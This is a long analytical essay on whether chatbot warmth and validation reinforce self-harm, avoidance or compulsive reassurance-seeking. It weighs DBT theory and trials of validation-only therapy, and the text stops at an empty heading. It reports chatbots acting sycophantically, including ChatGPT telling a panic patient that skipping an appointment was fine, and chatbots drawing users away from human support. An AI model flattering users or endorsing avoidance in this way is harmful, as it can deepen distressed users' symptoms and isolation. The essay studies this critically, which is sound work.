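| Listener | P(warmth given self-harm) | P(warmth without self-harm) | Contingency |
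|---|---|---|---|
| A busy friend who rallies in a crisis | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| The same friend, after making more time on ordinary days | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A DBT therapist on the phone, under the twenty-four-hour rule | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.70 |
| A uniformly warm chatbot | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The busy friend is warm on nine out of ten occasions when Ruth has hurt herself and on three out of ten when she hasn't, so self-harm triples her chance of a kind reply. The friend is behaving reasonably, since most people respond quickly to an emergency and slowly to a message about the weekend. The chatbot is kinder to Ruth after self-harm than the friend is, but it is just as kind when she writes about a recipe, so it doesn't reward self-harm in particular.

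Behaviour analysts have based a treatment on this, called *noncontingent reinforcement*. They give a person what has been rewarding a problem behaviour, but on a timer, whatever she does. Vollmer, Iwata and colleagues tried it in 1993 with three women with developmental disabilities whose self-injury was sensitive to attention. The women got attention at set intervals, and their self-injury fell substantially. Fisher and Piazza report results consistent with this in *The effects of contingent and noncontingent attention on self-injury and self-restraint*. A person with plenty of attention has less reason to seek more, and injuring herself no longer brings any extra.

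This is a problem for the view that a chatbot's constant warmth must reinforce self-harm, but it doesn't make the chatbot a treatment. Noncontingent reinforcement typically includes withholding the reward when the behaviour occurs, whereas a warm chatbot responds to an injury as kindly as to anything else. A reward given on a timer may also strengthen whatever happened just before it. And the method depends on knowing that attention is what rewards the behaviour. If Ruth hurts herself because it calms her, being kind to her regardless of what she does doesn't change her reason for doing it.

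Uniform warmth has another drawback. By the same calculation, if the chatbot is warm with a probability of 0.95 whether or not Ruth goes to her neighbour's, it gives her no special reward for going. DBT therapists want their approval to mean something so that they can use it to encourage change. A chatbot that approves of everything lacks that influence, whether it would have been used for good or harm.

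### What brings the danger back

The reassuring result holds only if the chatbot's warmth is uniform. Clinicians writing in *Risky loops*, a New York Times piece in DT Next, say chatbots generally match a user's emotional intensity. Suppose a chatbot is polite about the recipe but tender about the injury. Using invented numbers again, the probability of a very warm reply might be 0.80 after self-harm and 0.30 otherwise. The contingency is then 0.50, close to the busy friend's. Training can also push chatbots towards this pattern, since researchers have found that making models warmer makes them more sycophantic when users disclose vulnerability.

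Some published estimates come close to the terms in this sum. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two companion services, Character.AI and Replika. They sorted users' messages by kind of vulnerability and the chatbots' replies by type, then estimated how likely each type of reply was after each kind of message. One type of reply was "relational caring", where the chatbot tells the user that it is there for them.

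With GPT-4.1, they compared conversations centred on emotional support with casual ones. Caring replies were 13 percentage points more likely in the emotional conversations when a user expressed distress with no outside cause, and 16 points more likely when the user's message was neutral. The second result is firmer because it survived the strictest statistical correction. Someone who has been describing her troubles seems to get extra affection even when she mentions the weather. Warmth may therefore depend little on the latest message within such a conversation, but being in distress does bring more of it than chatting casually. The study's categories don't single out self-harm, so it can't show how much warmth depends on a user mentioning it.

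A user's own habits can make warmth contingent on distress even if the chatbot is equally warm every time. Imagine that Ruth opens the app on nine out of ten evenings when she has hurt herself and two out of ten when she hasn't, and that it responds warmly 95% of the time in either case. She then gets warmth on about 86% of the evenings when she has hurt herself and 19% of the others, a difference of 67 percentage points. She could have had the same warmth on those other evenings too, but she seldom opened the app. For noncontingent warmth to work as it did for Vollmer's participants, it has to arrive without a crisis to prompt it, and most chatbots wait for the user to write.

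The relief that rewards avoidance doesn't depend on the chatbot's warmth. When the panic patient stayed at home, the dread lifted because there was no longer an appointment to dread. In this case, a chatbot that only comforts leaves the avoidance in place without adding to it. That is worse than a therapist who would have coaxed the patient out of the door, but perhaps no worse than having nobody to ask.

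ChatGPT played an active part by giving the patient permission to avoid. Such permission makes skipping more likely, and it may also reduce the guilt that follows. People who skip appointments often feel guilty, which slightly discourages them from doing it again, but they have less to feel guilty about if a chatbot has already described staying at home as being gentle with themselves. A chatbot whose responses were perfectly uniform could have this effect on every user who asked.

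Uniform validation does the most damage by rewarding people for turning to the chatbot. Suppose the person who worried about being likeable has a 0.95 probability of getting reassurance by asking for it and a 0.05 probability by waiting for someone to volunteer it. The contingency is the difference between the two, 0.90. Although the chatbot's reliability gave self-harm no special reward, it gives asking a very large one. PsyPost's *Unsupervised AI chatbot use may unintentionally reinforce psychiatric symptoms* describes this as negative reinforcement.

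Users give some reasons why someone might turn to a chatbot instead of people. Three of the Reddit entries in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) mention knowing that AI cannot be hurt, and one user wrote, "I can't disappoint them." In the survey responses in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), one person reported that depending on chatbots for emotional support hindered them from seeking help from friends, family or professionals, while another found that chatbots made loneliness easier to get through. Dohnány et al., in a theoretical paper, propose a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a user's biases strengthen maladaptive beliefs and deepen the user's isolation. These accounts make it plausible that chatbots displace human support, but a few volunteers' comments can't show how often this happens.

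Rewarding someone for turning to a chatbot is not always harmful, either. If Ruth writes to one when she would otherwise have hurt herself, she has done something like calling her DBT therapist for coaching, which DBT actively encourages. The habit becomes a problem if it replaces something better, such as asking Joan what happened or letting a worry pass unanswered.

### Soothing in place of learning

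DBT therapists assume that many clients never learned to manage intense emotions. They usually teach these skills in a separate class because, as Brown explains, clients so often arrive at individual sessions in crisis that there is little time for learning. The same problem would arise with a chatbot that people open mainly in a crisis.

Comfort can also interrupt the kind of learning that happens in *exposure*. A therapist helps a client stay with something she fears that isn't very dangerous, until she learns that the catastrophe doesn't come and that she can stand the fear. Distraction or any other escape can disrupt this learning. If the panic patient had gone to the appointment, they might have found that the dread peaked in the waiting room and then faded. Someone who gets a soothing message whenever the dread starts may come to believe that the message made it fade.

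This argument doesn't assume anything about contingency or require the user to feel frustrated, so it is the easiest of the three to apply to a chatbot. But it predicts a fairly mild effect. The user's coping would fail to improve rather than get worse, like the swimming of a child who always wears armbands. To show that comfort makes coping worse, one would have to show that the user would otherwise have practised something useful, or that old skills fade when she stops using them. A user who would otherwise have lain awake worrying has missed very little useful practice.

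Comfort may also teach a new skill. Brown writes that validation helps clients regulate anger, contempt and shame, and shows them how to validate themselves. Ruth might read "of course you're hurt" often enough to start saying it to herself before she reaches for her phone.

Chatbots often do suggest other ways to cope. Chu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 leaned towards advice when users expressed distress with no outside cause. It was 25 percentage points more likely to give advice than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika. The conversations came from different studies with different users, so this isn't a clean comparison of the products. Still, it suggests that some users are told about other ways to cope, so the complaint that they learn none is stronger if it is about practice. Reading a list of breathing exercises is very different from practising one on a bad night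 and having someone ask later how it went.

### Other ways in which a chatbot is unlike a therapist

A DBT client agrees before treatment starts that reducing self-harm comes first. If her commitment weakens, the therapist can return to that stage and renew it. A chatbot user has usually made no such agreement, which makes pressure to change harder to apply and to justify. A therapist who insists on discussing self-harm is holding the client to her own decision, but a chatbot that did so might be overriding what the user came for.

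The chatbot also has no diary card, so it has no record of an injury unless the user mentions it. Ruth could discuss Joan with it every evening for a month, and thank it each time, while her self-harm doubled. A therapist who was being too soothing would at least see the increase on the card.

Clinicians emphasise that chatbots don't get tired. In DT Next, they argue that loved ones eventually become exasperated by the same worries, which often prompts people to seek professional help. This surely happens, but clinicians only see the people who did seek help, and others may have learned to keep quiet. Linehan's theory also gives a reason to doubt the value of exhaustion. Parents who hold out and then give in when the child is most upset teach her to escalate, and a worn-out friend can easily do the same. A listener who never tires doesn't teach people to escalate, but doesn't end the conversation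 either.

Chatbots may show something like fatigue, though. Chu and colleagues found that over four weekly conversations with the same users, GPT-4.1 became about 8 percentage points less likely each week to ask follow-up questions about distress with no outside cause. It also became more likely to set boundaries or refer users elsewhere, but outright challenges made up only a small part of that increase. Users therefore got fewer of the questions that a chain analysis depends on, and hardly any more of the disagreement that clinicians think a tired friend provides.

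Most users are also unlike the people Linehan designed DBT for. About two-thirds of the user messages that Chu and colleagues classified showed no vulnerability. Someone who copes reasonably well and sometimes complains to a chatbot has no dangerous habit for its warmth to reinforce, and probably doesn't need skills training. The arguments matter most for the minority in severe distress, which may not be tiny, because people in severe distress seem more likely to seek support from chatbots.

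Other people can push a user to change when a chatbot doesn't. If Ruth's sister asks on Monday what she's going to do about Joan, it may not matter that the chatbot never did. A therapist can also use what the client brings from conversations with a chatbot. This protection is weakest for isolated users, and it would weaken for others if the chatbot replaced the people in their lives. Comfort alone could therefore affect two users very differently, even if they received identical replies.

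### What each argument predicts

Each argument predicts something researchers could observe. The reinforcement argument has several rows because warmth, permission and the reward for asking could each have an effect without the others.

| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | People in severe pain who get only comfort become angry or hopeless, and many stop using the chatbot | They feel understood, and they seek further help as often as people who got comfort and a plan |
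| Reinforcement: warmth after self-harm | Self-harm becomes more frequent when it brings extra warmth, but not when warmth is the same regardless | Extra warmth after self-harm makes no difference to how often it happens |
| Reinforcement: permission to avoid | People told that it's fine to skip something skip it more often, and do so more readily the next time | They turn up as often as people who got sympathy without permission |
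| Reinforcement: reward for asking | Users bring back the same worry sooner and more often, and turn less to other people or their own resources | The questions tail off, or the chatbot mainly replaces self-harm or time spent worrying alone |
| Skills | Users feel better after a conversation but cope no better when they can't use the chatbot | They cope with later distress on their own as well as people who practised skills |

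## What happened when therapists validated without pressing for change?

Linehan, Dimeff and colleagues (2002) tested a treatment that kept DBT's acceptance strategies but left out its change strategies. In *Dialectical behavior therapy versus comprehensive validation therapy plus 12-step*, they studied 23 women with heroin dependence and borderline personality disorder, randomly assigning eleven to a year of DBT and twelve to a year of Comprehensive Validation Therapy. Psychiatric Times' *Dialectical Behavior Therapy for Patients Dually Diagnosed With Borderline Personality Disorder* describes the validation therapy as based purely on acceptance, with no direct emphasis on changing behaviour. The women who received it also took part in 12-step programmes such as Narcotics Anonymous. Everyone in the trial took a replacement opioid three times a week.

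Urine tests, also done three times a week, showed that opiate use fell in both groups. If comfort without pressure keeps people stuck, the twelve women in the validation group should have gone on using heroin much as before. In the last four months of treatment, however, their use rose significantly, while the DBT group kept its gains. Four months after treatment ended, 33% of the validation group's tests were positive for opiates, compared with 27% of the DBT group's, and the researchers considered both figures low. Both groups' psychological symptoms had also improved.

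All twelve women in validation therapy stayed for the whole year, compared with seven of the eleven (64%) in DBT. The frustration argument predicts the reverse, that clients who get warmth but no help will give up. DBT's retention was not unusually low. *Identifying Mechanisms of Change in Dialectical Behavior Therapy for Substance Use Disorders* (Kwon, 2025) describes an earlier trial with drug-dependent women in which DBT also kept 64% of its clients, while ordinary community treatment kept 27%. Validation therapy seems to have been exceptionally good at retaining clients. But heroin use among the women who stayed in it gradually rose again, so attendance was a poor guide to progress, and frequent use of a chatbot may be too.

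The DBT clients also reported their heroin use more accurately than the validation clients did. This is surprising, because a therapist who never presses for change seems to give a client little reason to hide a lapse. Perhaps recording their drug use on diary cards every day got the DBT clients into the habit of honesty. Perhaps the validation clients, who were also in 12-step programmes, were ashamed to admit a lapse or didn't want to disappoint a therapist who had been so kind. Whatever the reason, a therapist who relied on what the validation clients told her would have thought they were doing better than they were.

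### How much can 23 women show?

In a group of twelve, one woman whose tests went from all negative to all positive would raise the group's figure by about eight percentage points, which is more than the gap between the groups at the end. The late rise in the validation group was statistically significant, but a few relapses could have produced it. If the women who left DBT were using more heroin than those who stayed, and the later tests of those who left are missing, DBT's average also looks better than it should.

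Lundh, Petersson and Wolgast (2016), in *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research*, examined this trial and seven others on borderline personality disorder. They classed it as showing no significant difference in efficacy between the two treatments, and found no published data on how closely the therapists had followed either one. The DBT clients received more therapy, and the trial's researchers had a stake in DBT. Both should have favoured DBT, so it is striking that DBT didn't outperform the other treatment more clearly.

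The replacement opioid probably accounts for much of the early improvement. *Building a Group-Based Opioid Treatment (GBOT) blueprint*, a study of how clinics run group treatment, notes that in trials individual counselling had no consistent effect beyond that of well-managed medication. Both groups received the medication, so it can't explain why they diverged, but it may have hidden how weak validation was. A woman with only a sympathetic therapist, and no medication to hold off withdrawal, might have done much worse.

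The 12-step programmes are a bigger problem for treating this as a test of validation alone, because they ask members to give up drugs completely. So although the women's therapists didn't press them to change, the programmes did. The programmes may have held the women's heroin use down for eight months, and validation by itself might have failed sooner. But the pressure to change could also have caused the late rise. Kwon describes a known weakness of abstinence-based treatment, which is that people who slip once often feel so ashamed that they relapse fully.

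The larger trial that followed did not settle this. Kwon reports that it compared DBT with drug counselling in 125 people with borderline personality disorder and opioid dependence, and that opiate use fell with both. Drug counselling also presses for change, so we can learn little from this result about what happens when therapists don't.

Linehan's team did not conclude that validation was a mistake with these clients. People who use drugs often drop in and out of therapy. Psychiatric Times explains that in the version of DBT designed for them, the therapist therefore validates heavily for the first several sessions and asks for less change than usual, then presses harder once the client is attached to her. This is at least consistent with a treatment that kept every client but later became less effective.

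### Suicidal adolescents

In a much larger trial sixteen years later, *Efficacy of Dialectical Behavior Therapy for Adolescents at High Risk for Suicide*, McCauley, Berk and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 173 adolescents, nearly all girls, to six months of either DBT or supportive therapy. All had attempted suicide at least once and had harmed themselves repeatedly. The supportive therapists emphasised acceptance, validation and a sense of belonging, and didn't teach coping skills. Both treatments included weekly individual and group sessions, and raters checked that therapists followed the manual for their treatment.

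The totals in the table shrink over time because some adolescents missed the later assessments.

| Outcome | DBT | Supportive therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted suicide in the six months before treatment | 71 of 86 (83%) | 71 of 87 (82%) |
| Attempted suicide during treatment | 7 of 72 (10%) | 14 of 65 (22%) |
| Attempted suicide in the six months after treatment | 5 of 71 (7%) | 6 of 58 (10%) |
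| No self-harm in the six months before treatment | 0 of 86 | 0 of 87 |
| No self-harm during treatment | 39 of 72 (54%) | 24 of 65 (37%) |
| No self-harm in the six months after treatment | 44 of 71 (62%) | 28 of 58 (48%) |

Adolescents did better with DBT than with supportive therapy during treatment. The researchers estimated that for about every six adolescents treated with DBT instead of supportive therapy, one more would stop harming herself. In the six months after treatment, the difference was no longer statistically significant because the supportive group had kept improving. One adolescent in the supportive group died by suicide during the follow-up, but this single death can't be attributed to the treatment.

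When the researchers estimated the missing results in a secondary analysis, they did find a lasting advantage for DBT. In the second six months, 51% of the DBT group and 32% of the supportive group didn't harm themselves at all. Joan Asarnow and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric News (2021), suggest that DBT may be especially good at helping young people stop harming themselves altogether.

In the six months before treatment, four in five adolescents in the supportive group had attempted suicide. During treatment, about one in five did. The therapy may not have caused this drop, because researchers recruited the adolescents when they were in serious trouble, often through hospitals, and people at their worst tend to improve whatever anyone does. No group went untreated, so nobody knows how much they would have improved anyway. Still, if acceptance without skills strongly reinforced self-harm,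 suicide attempts probably wouldn't have fallen so far.

The researchers also can't be sure that pressure to change gave DBT its advantage. DBT clients attended about 20 individual sessions on average, compared with 15 in supportive therapy. They also learned coping skills alongside their parents and could phone for coaching. Statistical checks gave no sign that the extra attendance explained the result, but McCauley and colleagues say they can't rule it out.

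This time DBT also kept more of its clients, with about three-quarters completing treatment compared with 55% in supportive therapy. The opposite happened with the heroin users. The better retention in DBT fits Linehan's memory of clients who grew tired of warmth, but adolescents may also be more likely to turn up when their parents are coming to a class.

### Was it the skills?

In *Dialectical Behavior Therapy for Suicidal Self-Harming Youth*, Asarnow, Berk and colleagues went back to the same trial and found some evidence of how DBT worked. According to NIMH's summary, *Improved emotion regulation in dialectical behavior therapy reduces suicide risk in youth*, the adolescents in DBT became better at managing their emotions, and this seems to have driven the reduction in self-harm. The skills argument predicts this result, because someone who has learned to calm herself when she panics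 has less need to self-harm.

Linehan, Korslund and colleagues (2015) tested the skills more directly by removing them from one version of DBT. In *Dialectical Behavior Therapy for High Suicide Risk*, they randomly assigned 99 suicidal women with borderline personality disorder to three groups. The first got standard DBT. The second got the skills class with a case manager, who helped with practical problems and crises, instead of a DBT therapist. The third had a DBT therapist who was forbidden to teach DBT skills, along with a weekly group for activities such as drawing and watching films.

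Suicide attempts fell by a similar amount in all three groups. Among women who injured themselves without suicidal intent at least once during the treatment year, those without skills training did so more often than those in the other two groups. The group without skills training also improved more slowly on depression, though it caught up the following year. In that group, 48% dropped out, compared with 24% in standard DBT.

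The trial compared teaching skills with not teaching them, so although it seems to support the skills argument strongly, it didn't test validation alone. The therapists who couldn't teach skills still pressed for change by coaching clients to use whatever skills they already had. The class that made the difference also taught DBT's acceptance skills, so the trial didn't separate change from acceptance.

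All of these women's therapists also used the same protocol for assessing suicide risk, because Linehan wasn't willing to risk a patient's life for the study. They had to fill in a form after every self-injury and whenever the risk increased. The researchers suspect that this attention by itself reduced suicidal behaviour, which would explain why all three groups did about equally well. A listener who reliably asks about self-harm may help even if they have no skills to teach.

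Ratnaweera, Hunt and Camp (2021), in *A Qualitative Evaluation of Young People's, Parents' and Carers' Experiences*, interviewed 18 young people who had completed DBT. One, a teenager in London, said that when she hurt herself during an earlier therapy, the therapist would ask what she could do better next time and then move on, so self-harm came to seem "a little bit normal". In DBT she had to go through a chain analysis each time, and she thought this had helped her to stop. The earlier therapist had asked for change, but only in passing. This is one person's account, and the study didn't interview people who had dropped out of DBT, but it suggests that how seriously a therapist takes an injury may matter as much as whether she mentions an alternative.

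Other work on how DBT helps is less conclusive. *Psychotherapies in opioid use disorder*, a review, reports that the clients who learn and practise the skills most also improve most in their suicidal behaviour, but people who are recovering may find it easier to practise. Kwon watched videos of sessions from the 125-person opioid trial and formed several hypotheses about what was helping, including that clients became more willing to feel their emotions. Her statistical tests did not support the proposed causal chains, but a good working relationship between client and therapist did predict lower opioid use. How DBT works in suicidal youth is even less certain, and *Covariation of symptomatic and mechanistic change during dialectical behavior therapy* (2026) notes that little work has explored it.

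### Supportive therapy often helps

Outside DBT, many therapists have offered warmth and careful listening as a treatment in its own right, and their clients generally do better than people who get nothing. *The efficacy of non-directive supportive therapy for adult depression* (Cuijpers, Driessen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 31 studies of therapists who listened and encouraged but didn't teach techniques. Their clients improved more than people in control groups did, by over half a standard deviation, which is a respectable effect for a psychological treatment. Other therapies did slightly better, but this advantage disappeared once Cuijpers and colleagues adjusted for which treatment each study's researchers preferred.

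Depressed clients may not be a fair comparison, since many of them don't have a dangerous habit to break. The trials that Lundh and colleagues reviewed are a closer comparison, because most of the patients harmed themselves. In one, the same therapists gave 24 patients either a modified form of DBT or client-centred therapy, which relies heavily on empathy. The patients in modified DBT did better, and Lundh and colleagues found no evidence that either group got more empathy or more therapy. This is some evidence for pressing for change, though the researchers preferred DBT, and only the DBT patients got an explanation of their problems designed for borderline personality disorder.

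Larger trials found no such gap. In one with 90 patients, DBT, a supportive psychodynamic therapy and a therapy focused on the relationship with the therapist had similar results. In another, with 180 patients, DBT did no better than general psychiatric management, even though the DBT patients received more therapy. Lundh and colleagues rated the second trial among the best controlled of the eight. Both of its treatments prioritised empathy and validation, so whatever they had in common may account for much of their benefit.

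Neither alternative was validation alone. General psychiatric management included psychodynamic therapy, and even a supportive psychodynamic therapist has ideas about what her patient should understand. The trial that found no significant difference among 90 people may also have been too small to detect a real one. These trials do rule out the idea that patients who harm themselves need DBT's particular kind of pressure.

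DBT's advantage may depend on the client. ACAMH's *DBT is effective for youth with high levels of emotion dysregulation* describes a further analysis of which young people in the adolescent trial benefited most. As its title indicates, DBT worked for those who had great trouble managing their emotions, the group Linehan had in mind from the beginning.

### What validation does within a session

While trials follow people for months, other studies measure how validation affects people's feelings over minutes or hours. Their results are mostly encouraging.

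In a DBT training clinic, researchers coded every use of Linehan's six levels of validation in 121 sessions with 35 clients. The total amount of validation had no significant relationship with how clients' feelings changed during the session. But when therapists used more of the higher levels, clients tended to end up with more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. Greater use of the lower levels, such as paying attention and reflecting back, was associated with a drop in positive feelings. Explaining a client's response by their history was associated with a rise in negative feelings, while radical genuineness was associated with more positive feelings and fewer negative ones.

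These are correlations, and a therapist may well bring up a client's childhood because the client is already upset. If the pattern is causal, though, flatterers are worst at the kind of validation that helped most, and the least helpful kind was close to what people imagine when they complain about therapists who only nod.

In *The within-person effects of validation and invalidation on in-session changes in affect*, Benitez, Cheavens and colleagues (2019) compared each of 52 clients with herself across sessions. Clients had fewer negative feelings after sessions in which they felt more validated than usual, and more after sessions in which they felt more invalidated. The calming effect of validation was clearest in clients with more features of borderline personality disorder, which fits Linehan's theory. However, the clients themselves judged how validating each session had been, and those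 who left feeling better may have remembered their therapist as kinder.

*An Examination of Observer-Rated Validation and Invalidation* (2016), an Ohio State University dissertation, used observers' ratings of 62 client-therapist pairs in three training clinics. When DBT therapists validated more, their clients were more depressed at the next session than their earlier symptoms would have predicted. Validation may not have caused this. The DBT clients were more severely ill than those in the other clinics, and a good therapist probably validates more when she can see a client is heading into a bad week. But the result shows why we can't assume a soothing session has done lasting good.

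Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of therapists reacting to their clients, but they are rather artificial. In *The who and what of validation*, Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) had 126 students in Toronto listen to recordings that asked them to imagine a painful rejection. In one, the listener's mother is disappointed by their exam marks, and in the other, they embarrass themselves at a job interview. The students rated twelve emotions, and a computer then commented on the strongest. It validated the emotion by telling them that 90% of others had reported the same, and invalidated it by giving the figure as 10%. Each student got both kinds of comment, after different recordings, and turned a dial to show how they felt.

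The effect of validation depended on the emotion. Among students who had trouble regulating their emotions, it improved mood more than it did for other students when they felt ashamed or sad, but it helped less when they felt afraid. Kuo and colleagues suggest that learning that most people feel the same comforts someone who is ashamed, because she is less alone with her defect, but that a frightened person may take it as a sign that there really is something to fear. They think challenging the fear, or exposure to it, may be more useful. If they are right, validation alone would do relatively little for Finkelstein and Rizvi's patient with panic disorder, even in the short run.

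Oddly, students also felt better after the invalidating message, which is a reason to be cautious about the experiment. On the 0-to-9 dial, their average rose from 4.34 to 5.46 after invalidation, but only from 4.07 to 4.21 after validation. Kuo and colleagues wonder whether the students were relieved that the recording was over, or just found the message interesting. The message stayed on the screen for ten seconds, and being told that you are unusual is milder invalidation than being told that you are ridiculous.

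Kuo and colleagues summarise earlier experiments that lasted longer. In one, students did stressful arithmetic while someone commented on their feelings. Invalidating comments made them feel worse and raised their heart rates, but validating comments left their negative feelings roughly unchanged. In another, validation did no better than a neutral response, while invalidation raised heart rates. In two studies of people in pain, validation led to less worry in one and less frustration in the other, but both compared it with invalidation. Much of the benefit of a validating reply may therefore come from avoiding invalidation.

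None of these studies looked at what people did next. The students never had to go back to the job interview, and a client who leaves a session calmer may still hurt herself days later. Feeling calmer could also make change easier. Kuo and colleagues recommend validating an ashamed client first and questioning her beliefs afterwards, when she can bear it. On that view, a therapist validates partly to prepare a client for change, and a listener who only validates prepares her for change without helping her make it.

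### Which of the three arguments fits best?

Of the three arguments, the skills argument fits these results. It predicts that people who are only comforted will improve less, or hold their gains less well, than people who also learn to cope. That is roughly what happened to the heroin users late in treatment and to the adolescents during it. The skills argument is also the only one with direct evidence for its mechanism, which comes from the adolescents who learned to manage their emotions and the women who injured themselves more often when nobody taught them skills. The effect is modest, and in both cases the people without skills training later closed much of the gap.

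The evidence on frustration is mixed. All the heroin users stayed in the validation treatment, whereas nearly half of the adolescents dropped out of supportive therapy. One possible explanation is that the heroin users had more practical help from elsewhere than the adolescents did. They had medication to prevent withdrawal and a 12-step programme with guidance on what to do, so their therapists' failure to offer solutions may not have felt like a refusal to help. If so, the people most likely to lose patience with pure validation are those who have no other source of practical help.

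These trials hardly test the reinforcement argument. None measured whether clients got extra warmth after hurting themselves, and a supportive therapist who follows her manual is presumably just as warm in other weeks. Self-harm fell among the adolescents in supportive therapy, which counts against the crude idea that any kindness after an injury makes the next one more likely. But that result isn't evidence about what happens when someone, such as a busy friend, is warm only in a crisis.

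As far as one can tell, none of these therapists practised sycophancy either. A therapist trained in Comprehensive Validation Therapy would not have told a client that she deserved to use heroin after a hard week. The trials tested therapists who validated a client's feelings without endorsing her behaviour or pressing her to change it. They are not evidence that ChatGPT's advice to skip the appointment was harmless, because no therapist in them gave advice like that.

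### Does the word "dialectical" add anything?

Some critics think the theory behind DBT claims more than evidence could support. Kronemyer (2017) sent the letter *Just What Is "Dialectical" About Dialectical Behavior Therapy?* to a psychiatry journal after a trial in which DBT failed to produce a significant improvement in suicidal veterans. He argues that in the philosophical tradition from Hegel to Marx, a thesis and its antithesis contradict each other and both give way to something new, whereas validation and change are compatible. In his view, the opposite of validation is rejection, and a client can be validated and later change without giving anything up. He thinks DBT is a good treatment with a misleading name, and that therapists should drop the philosophy and concentrate on emotion regulation.

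He is right that acceptance and change aren't logical opposites, and Ruth's therapist can say "of course you're hurt, and please don't block her tonight" without drawing on Hegel. A defender could reply that Linehan meant a practical tension. A client who hears "you must change" tends also to hear "you are the problem", so a therapist has to work to convey the first without the second. This is sensible clinical advice, but it isn't yet a prediction.

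One can turn it into a prediction by asking whether acceptance and change do more together than the sum of what each does separately. Testing this would take four groups: one that gets validation, one that gets change strategies, one that gets both and one that gets neither. Researchers would then calculate

Interaction = both − validation only − change only + neither

where each term is the percentage of clients who stop harming themselves. Suppose the figures were 20% with neither, 30% with validation only and 35% with change only. If the two simply add up, 45% of those who got both would stop, and the interaction would be zero. If 60% stopped, it would be 15 percentage points, and Linehan would have good evidence that the combination is special.

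A trial that compares DBT with validation has only two of the four groups. In the invented example, DBT would beat validation by 15 points even if the interaction were zero, so that result wouldn't show that DBT's effect is dialectical. Linehan's early clients rebelled against pure change and then against pure acceptance. Her experience with them covers the other combinations, but without any figures.

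The closest thing to a direct test is Shearin and Linehan (1992), which followed four pairs of clients and therapists and compared weekly ratings of the therapists with the clients' later suicidal behaviour. Clients showed less suicidal behaviour after their therapists combined acceptance with pressure to change than after they offered only one. Linehan's theory predicts this, but four clients can't establish it. The result might also arise because a client who is already doing better may find it easier to see her therapist as both kind and demanding.

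The argument about chatbots doesn't depend on whether validation and change strategies multiply each other's effects. If change strategies add anything to validation, a distressed person who gets only validation is missing something.

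## Does comfort after self-harm or avoidance make it more frequent?

The supportive therapists in those trials saw their clients every week, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Friends, partners and parents hear about only some crises, and they are often kindest when things are worst. If comfort reinforces harmful coping, the effect should be clearest in these relationships. The evidence for it is weak for self-harm and stronger for avoidance, but the harm from avoidance seems to come from helping someone avoid things rather than from sympathising with her.

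### What self-harm does for people

In 2004 the psychologists Matthew Nock and Mitchell Prinstein proposed that people keep harming themselves because of the consequences. Their *four-function model* sorts these consequences by whether they occur within the person or come from other people, and by whether they end something unpleasant or bring something wanted.

| | Something unpleasant stops | Something wanted begins |
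|---|---|---|
| Within the person | Dread or self-hatred eases | Someone who felt numb feels something |
| Between people | A row ends, or someone drops a demand | Someone offers comfort or attention |

One injury can have several of these effects. Ruth felt calmer on Saturday night, and if Joan had heard about the injury and rushed round, Ruth would have been comforted as well.

When asked soon after injuring themselves why they did it, people usually say it was for relief. *Ambulatory assessment of antecedents and consequences of non-suicidal self-injury* (Störkel, 2023) reviews studies that followed people through their daily lives. Participants gave relief as a reason for about 45% of injuries on average, and wanting to feel something for between 14% and 35%. They seldom mentioned other people. They gave escaping a task or somebody's company as a reason for 8% to 15% of injuries, and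 communicating with someone for 2% to 17%.

Social reasons look more common when researchers ask about self-harm in general. In a meta-analysis of 46 studies that Störkel cites, between 32% and 56% of people said they had self-harmed to communicate distress or get more support. The two sets of figures are compatible, because someone who self-harmed fifty times, but only once for that reason, is still counted in the second set.

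People may also be reluctant to admit to social reasons for self-harm, since "attention-seeking" is a common insult for those who do it. Turner (2015) found some sign of this in *Untangling the Impact of Social Context on Non-suicidal Self-injury*. Participants who tended to present themselves in a flattering light were less likely to say they injured themselves for revenge or to bond with friends, and more likely to say they did it to manage their emotions.

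Self-harm relieves distress less reliably than people's answers suggest. Of seven studies in Störkel's review that tracked negative feelings after self-harm, four found that the feelings eased, two found no change and one found that they got worse. Störkel also followed 51 women who injured themselves about once a week or more. Their tension and distress fell in the hours after an injury. Both also fell after the women resisted a strong urge, although the women felt worse before they felt better. Tension fell more steeply after an injury, but some of the relief would probably have come without it, and a person who always gives in to the urge never finds that out.

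To show reinforcement, researchers would also have to show that relief after one injury makes another more likely. None of the 35 articles in the review tested this directly, so the evidence is incomplete even for relief.

### When other people find out

Turner's own study comes closest to testing whether comfort rewards self-harm. The participants were 60 young adults, mostly women, who had injured themselves at least ten times, most recently within the past year. Every evening for two weeks, they rated how supportive their partners, parents and friends had been that day. They also recorded their urges to self-injure, whether they had acted on them, and whether anyone knew.

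Thirty-one of them injured themselves, on 90 days in all, and on 63 of those days nobody else knew. Occasional rewards can keep a habit going, as with the parents in Linehan's theory who give in only sometimes, but people can't comfort someone after an injury they don't know about. A chatbot might be able to offer that comfort if people tell it things they hide from everyone else.

The other 27 injuries came from only ten people. A romantic partner knew about 25 of them and had been present for 14. The day after these injuries, participants' feeling of being supported rose by 0.48 standard deviations. After injuries that nobody knew about, it rose by 0.15, small enough to be chance. So participants did seem to feel more supported when somebody knew, as the reinforcement argument requires.

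There are other reasons for caution besides the small numbers. Turner tested each rise separately but didn't test the difference between them, so part of that difference may be chance. The diaries recorded how supported participants felt, and they may have felt closer to a partner who behaved no differently. When asked directly, participants said that 77% of the known injuries had made no difference to their relationships. Reinforcement can work without anyone noticing, so this doesn't rule it out, but it doesn't support it either.

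The reinforcement argument also requires the extra support to lead to more self-harm. Turner didn't test that. The analysis looked at support in general, whatever had prompted it.

| | When support was higher, the same day | When support was higher, the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Urges to self-injure | Weaker | Slightly stronger |
| Thoughts of self-injury | Less likely | No clear difference |
| Self-injury | Less likely | No clear difference |

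The increase in urges the next day was small (0.12 standard deviations), and it vanished when Turner's model also included conflict with other people. As explanations, Turner suggests that very visible help may make people feel incapable, or that support holds urges off and they return when it fades. By contrast, in another of the many tests, people were less likely to injure themselves after low-stress days with more support. Neither result is strong evidence until someone replicates it.

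### Other studies of daily life

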